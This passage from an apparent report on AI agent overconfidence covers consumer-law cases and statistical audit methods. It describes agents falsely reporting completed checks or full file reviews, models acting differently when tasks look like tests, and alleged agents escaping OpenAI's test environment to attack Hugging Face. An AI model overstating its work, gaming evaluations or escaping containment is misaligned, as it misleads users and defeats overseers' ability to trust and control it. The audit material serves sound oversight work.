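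In September 2022, the same month as the complaint, FTC staff published *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a report on deceptive design. Its discussion of false beliefs covers advertisements that look like independent articles and countdown timers on offers that don't expire. The staff advised companies to measure how a design affects customers' understanding, as well as sales and clicks. The advertisements and timers are fixed features of a page, whereas an agent writes a new report for every job.

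### A scan that had no effect on the result

A case about computer repairs involved reports more like an agent's. From 2009 to 2016, the retailer Office Depot offered free check-ups using PC Health Check, a program from Support.com. The program began with four questions, such as whether the computer had become slow or often crashed, and then appeared to scan for malware. The FTC alleged in 2019 that the scan had no connection to the malware result. A "yes" to any of the four questions made the program report symptoms of malware and recommend services that could cost hundreds of dollars.

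In 2012, an employee told managers that the program reported malware on a computer with nothing wrong with it. According to the FTC, Office Depot still told staff to turn at least half of all check-ups into sales and paid extra commission to those who met their weekly goals. It suspended the program in 2016, after a Seattle television station reported that stores were claiming to find malware on brand-new computers.

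Office Depot paid $25 million and Support.com paid $10 million. The Miami Herald reported that neither company admitted or denied the allegations. The FTC later sent 541,247 refund checks averaging $63.35.

An agent that opens 120 of 200 files and reports a complete review is also giving the result of a check it didn't carry out. Smyth and colleagues found overclaims of this kind. The FTC alleged that the two companies had configured PC Health Check to give false results, whereas a vendor may not have intended its agent to overclaim. But a vendor that learned how often this happened and kept advertising thorough reviews would be in a position much like Office Depot's after the 2012 complaint.

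The case also shows that a supplier can be liable for deceiving another company's customers. Office Depot sold the repairs under its own brand, but the FTC charged Support.com with providing "the means and instrumentalities" for the deception. The vendor of an AI agent may therefore be at risk along with the company that deploys it. But Support.com was more involved than many vendors would be, since it also carried out the repairs and shared the proceeds.

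### Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that a company can be liable for a chatbot's false statement even without evidence that the company meant to mislead. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission." The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statements because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

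The tribunal decided the case under the law of negligence, not a ban on deceptive practices. Jake Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave inaccurate or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but that did not excuse the airline, which had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

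An agent's confidence could matter under this test because it affects whether relying on the answer is reasonable. Moffatt's claim would probably have been weaker if the chatbot had said it wasn't sure and told Moffatt to check the linked page before booking.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. The tribunal also didn't decide whether a well-drafted contract term could have protected Air Canada, because the airline cited its terms but never produced them.

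### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

In October 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation began that summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover marketing materials, safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On October 26, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received such demands, but didn't name them.

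A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that a company broke the law. Neither report mentions overconfident agents, but the FTC could use the marketing materials it requested to compare what the companies advertised with what they knew.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, deals more directly with reliability. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as able to help run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business without disclosing that it can be wrong. It also accuses the company of falsely claiming that ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks.

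Florida also alleges that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotive language falsely represent the software as having human characteristics. If a court agreed, it would be treating the way a product talks as a representation by the company. A state could then make a similar argument about an agent that always sounds certain.

Florida's evidence about reliability is less specific than its allegations. The state cites a study in which about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events contained errors. That study covered several chatbots and only questions about news, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails at keeping farm records or writing code. OpenAI's success rates on the advertised tasks would be much better evidence, whether they helped Florida's case or OpenAI's.

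At least eight other states sued OpenAI in October. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice, and that OpenAI misled people into believing it tests the product adequately for safety. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model.

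California followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) concerns agents that allegedly escaped OpenAI's test environment in July and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. California alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how securely it tested and monitored its models. These claims concern OpenAI's statements about its safety practices, not whether an agent's confidence matches its results. The allegations in all these lawsuits remain unproven.

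### What European and British law adds

Under the EU's main law on misleading consumers, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, even accurate information can be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about, for example, the results to expect from a product. The practice must also be likely to change a decision about buying, paying for or keeping the product. Confident reports that hide an agent's failures could meet both conditions if they lead a subscriber to renew.

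A single wrong answer can be enough to break EU consumer law. The cable company UPC told a customer the wrong end date for a period he had paid for. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that it made no difference that UPC had misinformed only one customer, that the error was unintentional, or that the customer could have found the right date himself. The vendor of an AI agent would therefore struggle to defend a false answer as a rare, unintended error.

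The EU's AI Act has two relevant provisions, but neither fits most overconfident agents well. Since February 2025, one has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. An agent that sounds too sure as a side effect of training might not be "purposefully" deceptive. Refunding the wrong jacket also wouldn't cause significant harm, though false certainty about a medical emergency could.

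The Act also requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to declare accuracy levels in their instructions. It originally set August 2026 as the start date for most such systems, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it. Ordinary customer-service and programming agents generally fall outside the high-risk category. Even a provider covered by the duty could correctly declare a system's measured accuracy and still sell an agent that sounds certain when it's wrong.

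The planned Digital Fairness Act would deal more directly with deceptive design. In its work program, the European Commission scheduled a proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and member states would still have to approve it, so the Act imposes no duties in December 2026.

The unfair-practice rules in the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 have applied since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can enforce them directly, has said they cover AI agents' conduct in the same way as people's (HSF Kramer, *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers*, 2026). Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

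The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Businesses should prompt agents not to mislead customers by what they state or leave out, and shouldn't overstate what AI can do. In one example, a business whose agent finds the cheapest deals should prominently disclose how much of the market the agent has searched. By the same logic, an agent that has read 120 of 200 files should disclose that it hasn't read the rest.

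The guidance doesn't discuss tone or stated probabilities. It also isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but it indicates what the CMA will expect when it enforces the Act.

### Is a confident tone a claim?

An agent can convey certainty in several ways, some much easier to challenge than others. The assessments in the table extend the precedents above to situations they didn't cover.

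| What the agent does | Example | How easily the law could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a check it didn't make | "All tests pass," when it ran none | Easily, because the statement is false |
| States odds that are too high | "I'm 90% sure," when such answers are right 65% of the time | Fairly easily, with enough past results to compare |
| Gives a wrong answer without a hedge | "The error is in the login page" | Less easily, unless the answer concerns the customer's purchase or rights |
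| Acts without asking | Refunds one of two blue jackets | With difficulty, because the case depends on what the agent left out |

The best argument for treating tone as a claim is that people act on it. "Pre-approved" attracted more clicks than "excellent odds" because it sounded more certain. Users in the experiments by Rathi and colleagues often relied on an AI after seeing only a few confident opening words. If confident wording leads reasonable users to expect better results than the agent delivers, it has the same effect as an inflated success rate.

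But "pre-approved" also falsely implied that a card company had already made a decision. A plain answer such as "The error is in the login page" doesn't imply that anyone has verified it. People normally state their beliefs without attaching a probability, and listeners know the speaker may be wrong. If every plain answer implied near-certainty, every ordinary mistake would become a deceptive claim about reliability. Vendors might then add "I may be wrong" to every answer, which would leave users no better informed.

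The case against a vendor is stronger if it chose the agent's tone without regard to the agent's performance. Suppose the vendor's system prompt tells the agent never to express doubt, because doubtful answers lead to fewer sales. The confident wording would then be a sales technique applied to right and wrong answers alike. Without such an instruction, an authority would have to show that the overall impression misled users, and neither the Credit Karma case nor the Office Depot case establishes how to show that from tone alone.

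### Would a general warning be enough?

Many AI products carry a notice that they can make mistakes. ChatGPT has long displayed one, and OpenAI could cite it in response to Florida's complaint about the advertisements. Users who see the notice in every session can't reasonably believe the product is infallible, and may deserve less protection if they rely on it for something important.

However, users can't tell from a general notice which answers to doubt. The notice also conflicts with any report of specific checks, such as "fixed and tested." It might correct the belief that an agent never fails, but a false statement about testing would still be false.

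Credit Karma put one of its disclaimers more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link, and the FTC criticized such text as smaller and less noticeable than the claim it qualified. Air Canada's chatbot gave an easily visible link to the correct policy, but the link didn't excuse the chatbot's wrong answer. A warning should count for more when it concerns the specific task, such as "I couldn't run two of the tests."

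### Is a business buyer protected?

Many buyers of AI agents are businesses, and their legal protection depends on the country. Florida's statute protects "legitimate business enterprises" as well as consumers, and the FTC can treat a business as the deceived customer. The EU directive and the British unfair-practice rules protect individuals acting outside their trade or business, so a company there that buys a customer-service agent would usually have to rely on its contract, the law of misrepresentation, or separate and narrower rules on misleading advertising to businesses.

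A sophisticated buyer is also harder to deceive. It can run a trial, ask for logs and negotiate a warranty, so a court may expect it to know that a demonstration proves little about reliability. A court has less reason to expect this of a small shop, or of any buyer whose vendor won't disclose how often the agent fails.

Consumer law can hold a company liable to its customers for an overconfident agent it deployed, without penalising the vendor that made the agent overconfident. Under the CMA's guidance, a British shop is responsible if its agent gives a customer false information about a refund, even if the vendor trained the agent to sound certain. If the contract caps the vendor's liability, as most AI contracts do, the shop may be unable to recover the full cost from the vendor.

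### What internal tests would prove

Suppose a vendor tests two wordings for a programming agent to use when it reports finished work. The vendor randomly assigns each user to one wording, tracks whether they accept the work without checking it, and asks how likely they think it is to be correct. The work is equally good in both groups.

| Report | Work that is correct | Users who accept without checking | Users' average estimate that the work is correct |
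|---|---|---|---|
| "Fixed." | 70% | 80% | 92% |
| "Probably fixed, but I couldn't run two tests." | 70% | 50% | 72% |

If the vendor then chose "Fixed," these records would be stronger evidence than Credit Karma's. They would show that the wording changed what users did and also made their estimates 22 points too high, while the alternative left those estimates nearly accurate.

The acceptance rates alone would not prove this. If users had estimated 70% after "Fixed" and 45% after the hedged report, the confident version would have given the more accurate impression, and the vendor could fairly defend its choice. An authority therefore needs to know how often the work was correct and what users believed, as well as which version they accepted more often.

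Ignorance is a poor defense, though vendors might avoid testing their agents if the results can be used to prove what they knew. The FTC's reasonable-basis rule covers claims that a company hasn't tested. Florida law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, meaning one where the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted each misleading report separately, 1,000 reports could cost up to $10 million, more than three times what Credit Karma paid. The CMA also expects businesses to test agents before deploying them and to act on the results.

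A vendor that measures only how often users accept work and renew subscriptions may have very little evidence about tone. Its records would show that a confident version of the agent sold better, but not whether users understood how reliable the agent was. An investigator would have to test the agent and its users independently to find that out.

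## How can an auditor detect a bias toward confidence?

An auditor can detect a bias toward confidence by comparing an agent's claims about many tasks with how those tasks turned out. A few hundred checked results and simple arithmetic can show the bias. It is much harder to show that the vendor's financial incentives caused it, since an agent that is merely bad at judging its own work can produce the same numbers.

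### Why the usual score misses the bias

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across groups of tasks with similar stated confidence. The average gives larger groups more weight and doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks, and one always states 90% confidence while the other always states 50%, both score 0.20.

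The signed gap (mean stated confidence minus the success rate) distinguishes the two agents. It is +0.20 for the first and −0.20 for the second. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) and *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) subtract in the opposite order, so a negative value means overconfidence. An auditor therefore needs to check the convention before comparing figures.

A signed gap of zero doesn't prove that an agent is well calibrated, because overstatement on some tasks can cancel understatement on others. For this reason, *Beyond Deep Ensembles* reports the signed and unsigned errors together.

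The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance of outcomes + miscalibration − resolution.

The variance is s × (1 − s), where s is the overall success rate. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its success rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and s, so it is large when stated confidence sorts tasks into groups that mostly succeed and groups that mostly fail.

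An auditor can measure discrimination separately, as the chance that the agent stated higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares five agents that all succeed on 70% of tasks.

| What the agent states | Signed gap | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
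|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every task | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50% for every task | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 50%, at random | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% on tasks it gets right 90% of the time, 50% on tasks it gets right half the time | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The Brier score doesn't show the direction of a bias either, since the first two agents both score 0.25. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines measures of calibration and discrimination but uses only the Brier score for the "predictability" part of its overall reliability score. An overconfident agent and an underconfident one could therefore get the same predictability score.

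"Overconfidence" can also mean something different in a statistics paper. An agent that states a 30% chance of success and succeeds 10% of the time has overstated its chances by 20 points. *V-ECE* (2026), which splits calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts, would count this as underconfidence, because the agent was 70% sure it would fail and failed 90% of the time. Spiegelhalter's test, a common check described in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026), does not directly measure whether an agent exaggerates its chance of success either. It weights each error by 1 − 2p, where p is the stated chance of success, so overstatement on tasks below 50% offsets overstatement on tasks above 50%.

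### A test for direction

If every stated probability were accurate, the number of successes would on average equal the sum of those probabilities. The directional test measures how far short the agent fell, compared with the variation that chance would produce:

z = (sum of stated probabilities − number of successes) / √(sum of p(1 − p)).

If an agent states 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and succeeds at 70, the numerator is 90 − 70 = 20. The denominator is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so z is 20/3, or about 6.7. A well-calibrated agent's z would exceed 1.645 only about 5% of the time.

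This is the test of average calibration from *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (Sadatsafavi and Petkau, 2023), with the sign reversed so that a positive value means overconfidence. The paper's simulations suggest that the normal approximation behind the 1.645 cutoff works well once the sum of p(1 − p) reaches about 30. The sum here is only 9, so an auditor should calculate the probability exactly or simulate it. A calibrated agent would have 70 or fewer successes about once in 40 million audits, so the conclusion is safe here.

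If an agent always states 100%, the denominator is zero, and a single failure proves the agent wrong. The auditor can treat 100% as 99.5%, the lowest figure that rounds to it.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau add a second test to detect errors that cancel out. It sorts tasks from lowest to highest confidence and keeps a running total of the gap between predicted and actual successes. Suppose an agent states 50% confidence for 50 tasks and 90% for another 50, and succeeds on 35 of each. The directional test gives zero, because the agent predicted 70 successes and had 70. But the running total reaches 10 more successes than predicted after the first 50 tasks, then returns to zero. The second test checks whether chance could have produced a swing that large.

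### How many tasks an audit needs

Suppose an agent states 90% and really succeeds 85% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching this bias, with a 5% risk of accusing a calibrated agent, an auditor needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250 tasks.

Detecting a 10-point bias would take only about 70 tasks, but detecting a 2-point bias would take nearly 1,500. An audit of 50 tasks that finds no bias is therefore weak evidence that an agent is calibrated.

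These figures assume that the tasks are independent. Tasks from the same codebase or customer often fail together, which makes each additional one less informative. If tasks come in groups of m and the correlation between results in a group is ρ, the auditor must multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so the auditor needs 550 tasks instead of 250.

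An auditor who runs 50 tasks five times each should treat the 250 results as a sample of 50. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt as one unit, however many answers a model gives to it, because those answers share the prompt's content and often the same mistakes.

The auditor should also test confidence in whole jobs instead of single steps. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of each step and right 95% of the time. It will complete a ten-step job without error about 60% of the time if its errors are independent, but 95% of the time if they all fall in the same few jobs. An agent can therefore be calibrated on each step but not on the whole job, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They also measured confidence at several points during runs of up to 50 steps and found that combining the measurements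 could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. An auditor should analyze estimates from the start, middle and end of a run separately.

### The choice of tasks can reverse the result

An agent whose confidence hardly changes will look underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked language models to recommend items and checked whether the items existed in a catalog. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in every condition, while the share of real items ranged from 39% to 99%. On a film catalog, all four models were underconfident, with average confidence of 78% to 86% when at least 97% of their recommendations were real. Where only 39% of items were real, average confidence was still at least 67%, so the model must have overstated its accuracy by at least 28 points.

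A vendor could pass an audit by supplying easy tasks. The auditor should draw tasks at random from the work customers give the agent, and add a separate sample of any harder work that the vendor advertises. The auditor should also keep results for easy and hard tasks separate, because an agent that understates its chances of success on one and overstates them on the other could have a combined signed gap near zero.

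### Can rescaling repair the bias?

Rescaling against past results can correct a uniform shift in an agent's confidence, but it can't bring back lost information.

Dey and colleagues divide the expected Brier score into unavoidable randomness, information missing from the stated confidence, and calibration error. In their example, a model is right 80% of the time, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. If it states 90% confidence for every answer, its Brier score is 0.17. Rescaling to 80% removes all the calibration error and lowers the score to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes entirely from missing information, because a user who sees only "80%" can't tell which answers are wrong, though anyone who knew where the model had confused the units could predict every failure.

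To tell which problem an agent has, the auditor can fit a rescaling curve on half of the tasks and apply it to the other half. If the gap disappears and the agent's discrimination is good, the problem was mostly a shift. Rescaling that preserves the order of the estimates doesn't change discrimination, so it can't help an agent whose discrimination score is near 0.50. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited agents answering questions and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Displaying 82% would correct the average, but almost all its answers were in the top confidence group, so users would still have little idea which ones to check.

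Kaddour and colleagues tried a skeptical prompt, a request to look for bugs. Such a prompt adds information only if it lowers confidence more on failures than on successes.

An agent's logs may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, estimates the chance of success from features of the whole run. The method beat strong alternatives on both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. If an auditor can predict failures from the logs but not from the agent's own estimates, the vendor could have given users a better warning.

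### Agents that never state a probability

Many agents don't state their confidence as a number, but an auditor can infer their average confidence from how often they escalate decisions, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did for their eight models. Suppose an agent escalates 50% of decisions when told that its accuracy is 70%, 30% when told 80%, and 10% when told 90%. If it escalates 20% when it isn't told its accuracy, it is acting as if it were about 85% accurate, because 20% is halfway between the rates for 80% and 90%. If its real accuracy is 75%, it is overconfident by about 10 points.

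By comparing the agent with itself, the auditor can also distinguish overconfidence from a low escalation threshold. Here the agent escalates half the time when its accuracy is about 70%, so the auditor can treat that as its threshold and compare it with the one that suits the user's costs.

The inference depends on the agent believing the figure and using it as it does its own judgment, and on a clear relationship between accuracy and escalation. With 250 decisions, an escalation rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5 points, which corresponds to 2.5 points of accuracy in this example. If the agent responded only a quarter as strongly to the figure, the margin would be 10 points of accuracy. Several of the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested sometimes escalated more when told a higher accuracy, so one escalation rate could match two different levels of confidence.

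An auditor can check a random sample of completion reports against the work itself, then calculate the share of "done" reports that are false and the share of failures that the agent disclosed. The second rate matters because an agent could avoid false reports by never saying that anything is finished. When a report claims a specific check, such as running a test or reading a file, the auditor can use the logs to verify it.

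AI can do some of this checking. *CUAAudit* (2026) tests AI models as auditors of agents that operate computers, by having each model estimate the probability that a task is done and comparing its answer with the benchmark's. But an AI judge makes mistakes too, and an auditor has to correct for them. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of an agent's reports, and human checks show that it accepts 95% of true reports and 40% of false ones. The formula in Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, gives the real share of true reports:

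(0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 73%.

Measuring the judge's errors also takes human work, often more than the judge saves. Choi and colleagues paired eight models as judges and answerers on a large set of exam questions. Even under ideal conditions, using a judge required fewer human checks than checking a random sample in only 6 of the 56 pairs. On a second test, with images, using a judge did not reduce the number of human checks for any pair.

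### Following up silent exits

If a vendor counts a conversation as resolved when the customer leaves without replying, an auditor can test that claim by following up on a random sample of those conversations.

Suppose the auditor contacts 200 such customers and 120 reply, of whom 102 got a right answer. That is 85% of those who replied, but the rate may differ among the 80 who didn't. If all 80 got wrong answers, the true rate is 102/200 = 51%, and if all got right ones, it is 182/200 = 91%. Choi and colleagues use the same arithmetic for model answers that nobody has checked. The range is wide because 40% of the customers didn't reply, and contacting more customers won't narrow it unless a larger share respond.

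Checking the agent's answers against the company's policies and records avoids most of this problem, because it doesn't require customers to reply. The auditor can also look for customers who called or emailed about the same issue within a few weeks. A survey is still useful for learning whether people could act on a correct answer.

If staff review only conversations in which the agent seemed unsure, they will miss its confident errors. Choi and colleagues instead divide answers into confidence bands and sample at random within each. With 200 checks of answers from GPT-5.5, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when larger bands got proportionally more checks, but 4.6 points when every band got the same number. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so an auditor loses little by not using bands.

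### Does the product make the agent more confident?

An auditor can look for a commercial cause by giving an agent the same tasks in two settings. In the neutral setting, the auditor asks the agent how likely its work is to be correct. In the product setting, the agent runs with the vendor's real instructions, tools and interface, where a confident report leads users to delegate more and so earns the vendor more. The difference in overconfidence between the two settings is an estimate of what the product adds to the agent's existing bias.

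Arghal and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a simulated game instead of a real product. If an agent redoes the work in each setting, its overconfidence can grow either because it states higher confidence or because its work gets worse. An auditor can rule out worse work by having the agent finish the work first and then asking about the same finished work in both settings. Any difference in overconfidence must then come from how the agent reports its confidence.

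Suppose an agent completes 200 tasks and gets 75% of them right. Its average stated confidence is 78% in the neutral setting and 86% in the product. The agent's own judgment then accounts for 3 points of overconfidence, and the product adds 8. If the difference between the two settings has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 8 points are 5.7 times their standard error, far more than chance would explain. This comparison needs fewer tasks than a test of calibration because luck in the outcomes affects both settings equally. About 100 tasks would be enough to detect a 5-point difference.

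Something other than revenue could still explain the 8 points. A product's instructions may be longer than the neutral ones, call for short answers, or set a cheerful tone. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) gave a small open model the same tasks with different wording. Praising caution reduced confident errors, while praising competence produced shorter and riskier answers. The auditor should therefore remove the commercial parts of the product's instructions one at a time. If deleting "encourage the customer to let you handle it" removes 6 of the 8 points, that instruction causes most of the difference.

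This comparison can miss a bias introduced during training. If users' ratings taught the model to sound sure, it may sound equally sure in both settings. To find that bias, an auditor needs versions of the model from before and after the relevant training, which only the developer can provide.

### Inferring a motive from the errors

Economists can infer a forecaster's apparent priorities without seeing any instructions. A loss function assigns a penalty to each possible error. It is lopsided if it penalizes understating more than overstating by the same amount, or the reverse. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, start with a family of loss functions and find the one that would make the observed forecasts rational.

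The idea is easy to apply to an agent's success estimates. Suppose cost rises with the square of the error, and an understatement costs k times as much as an overstatement of the same size. If the true chance of success is p, an agent that states f has an expected cost of

k × p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f².

The first part is the cost of having understated a success, and the second is the cost of having overstated a failure. The agent minimizes the total when

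f/(1 − f) = k × p/(1 − p).

The stated odds are k times the true odds. An agent that states a 90% chance of success is giving odds of 9 to 1. If it succeeds 70% of the time, the true odds are about 2.3 to 1, so k is about 3.9. The agent behaves as if understating its chances were penalized nearly four times as heavily as overstating them.

A single value of k is weak evidence of a lopsided loss, since an agent that misjudges its work could produce the same value. But a lopsided loss also predicts how the bias should change with difficulty. With k at 3.9, an agent should state about 79% when its true chance of success is 50%, and 97% when its true chance is 90%. An auditor can test this by calculating k separately for easy and hard tasks, or for long and short ones. If k stays about the same, a lopsided loss is a plausible explanation.

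For Claude Opus 4.5, k differed between the two programming experiments described earlier. On the hard tasks, the model estimated a 64% chance of success before starting and succeeded 27% of the time, so k was about 4.8. On the easier tasks, it estimated 77% and succeeded 81% of the time, so k was about 0.8. The comparison is rough, partly because it uses averages, but a fixed preference for overstatement can't explain both results. Poor judgment of difficulty can.

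Even a stable k wouldn't establish a motive. The method assumes that the forecaster knows the true odds and chooses what to report, which is doubtful for agents that can barely recognize their own failures. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that standard tests have little ability to distinguish irrational forecasters from rational ones with a lopsided loss function. And if an agent's loss function is lopsided, the reason could be revenue, users' ratings or a benchmark that rewards guessing.

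### What rain forecasts show about motive

Commercial weather forecasts show how easily an auditor can infer the wrong motive from a bias. A company that sells forecasts has a plausible reason to exaggerate the chance of rain, because customers may mind getting wet without warning more than carrying an umbrella they don't need.

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of the company's forecasts with rainfall at 42 places in the United States. The same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained 18.0% of the time. With 17,338 forecasts, the directional test gives a z of about 19. This z overstates the certainty because one storm can affect several cities, but the bias is still hard to attribute to chance.

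When the company forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Taken alone, this implies a k of about 4.3, as if an unexpected shower were over four times as bad as a false alarm. But same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, which implies a k close to 1, so a single lopsided loss function doesn't fit both results.

Bickel and Kim offer a more mundane explanation. The company's forecasters set the probabilities indirectly by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the numbers to match. The software seemed to treat all probabilities below 30% as nearly equivalent, because they all counted as dry. The eight-day forecasts, which people rarely edited, had the same average bias as the same-day ones.

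Bickel and Kim didn't test for a lopsided loss, so they haven't ruled one out. But a meteorologist at the company told them how the forecasts were made, which they couldn't have learned from rainfall data. An auditor of AI agents will often need similar help from someone at the vendor.

An auditor can also compare forecasters with different incentives. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million rain forecasts from the public National Weather Service and two commercial companies. An auditor could compare customers of the same agent who pay for each resolution with those who pay for each conversation. The two groups should be similar, and ideally the vendor would assign the payment plans at random. If the agent escalates less only where escalation costs the vendor a fee, revenue becomes a much more likely cause.

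### What can mislead an auditor

Users tend to delegate tasks when an agent sounds confident and do the rest themselves, so nobody learns how the agent would have done on the rest. This hides underconfidence. It can also exaggerate overconfidence, because the delegated tasks are more likely to be ones where the agent's estimate happened to be too high. An auditor can correct for this by running a random sample of the undelegated tasks in a test environment and giving each one more weight. If users kept 400 tasks and the auditor runs 40 of them, each should count as 10.

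**Disputed results.** Suppose an agent states 75% confidence in each of its code changes. If 75% of them pass the automatic tests but the project's maintainers would accept only 55%, the signed gap is zero or 20 points, depending on which counts as success. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that the definition of success can change which method of estimating confidence ranks best. The auditor should choose a definition in advance and give it to the agent when asking for an estimate. Reviewers will still disagree about some tasks. If they disagree about 5% of them, the signed gap could move by up to 5 points, which is as large as the bias a 250-task audit is designed to find.

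Some vendors update their agents several times a week, so a long audit may mix versions with different biases. Old outputs may also disappear. The Weather Channel didn't archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to record them at the same time every day. They had planned to use the company's own rainfall records, but these didn't cover the same hours as the forecasts. Similarly, a vendor's records of resolved conversations might not match what customers need to know.

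A model may behave more cautiously when a task looks like an evaluation. Ahmed and colleagues found that test-like wording made their model write longer reasoning, often by hundreds of characters, without consistently improving its accuracy. They studied only one model, but the effect could distort a comparison in which the neutral setting looks like a test and the product doesn't. An auditor might then blame commercial incentives for a difference caused by the model's caution during the test. Using both test-like and ordinary wording in each setting would separate the two effects.

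### A protocol for an audit

1. Before collecting data, write down which tasks to test, what counts as success, how large a bias matters and which tests will decide the result. Someone who runs 20 tests at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the agent is perfectly calibrated.
2. Draw tasks at random from customers' real work, with a separate sample of any harder work the vendor advertises. Plan for at least 250 unrelated tasks in each sample to detect a 5-point bias at 90% confidence, and more if tasks are related.
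3. Ask the vendor to keep one version of the agent available throughout the audit. Otherwise, record the version and its instructions with every run, and analyze each version separately.
4. Save every estimate, question and completion report before anyone knows the outcome.
5. Have reviewers check the work without seeing the agent's confidence. Give some tasks to two reviewers, and show how the result changes if disputed tasks count as successes or as failures.
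6. Run a random share of the tasks that users kept or the agent escalated, and weight them to represent the rest.
7. Report the signed gap with its margin of error, the directional test, calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination. Show easy and hard tasks separately.
8. If the agent states no probabilities, infer its confidence from escalation with and without a supplied accuracy figure. Check random samples of its completion reports and of any silent exits that the vendor counts as successes.
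9. Fit a rescaling curve on half of the tasks and test it on the other half, to learn how much of the bias the vendor could remove without changing the model.
10. Ask the agent about the same finished work in the neutral and product settings, using both test-like and ordinary wording. If confidence is higher in the product, remove the commercial instructions one at a time.
11. Request the vendor's pricing rules, training rewards and user experiments. Attribute the bias to revenue only if changing a commercial feature changes the agent's confidence, or if the records show that the vendor knew of the bias and kept it because it paid.

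## What would make honest reporting pay?

An agent bluffs when it claims high confidence on a task it will probably fail. Honest reporting pays when a failure costs the vendor more than a bluff can earn. Departing customers, published error rates, contract penalties and outside auditors can raise the cost of failure, but each works only under certain conditions.

### What each failure must cost

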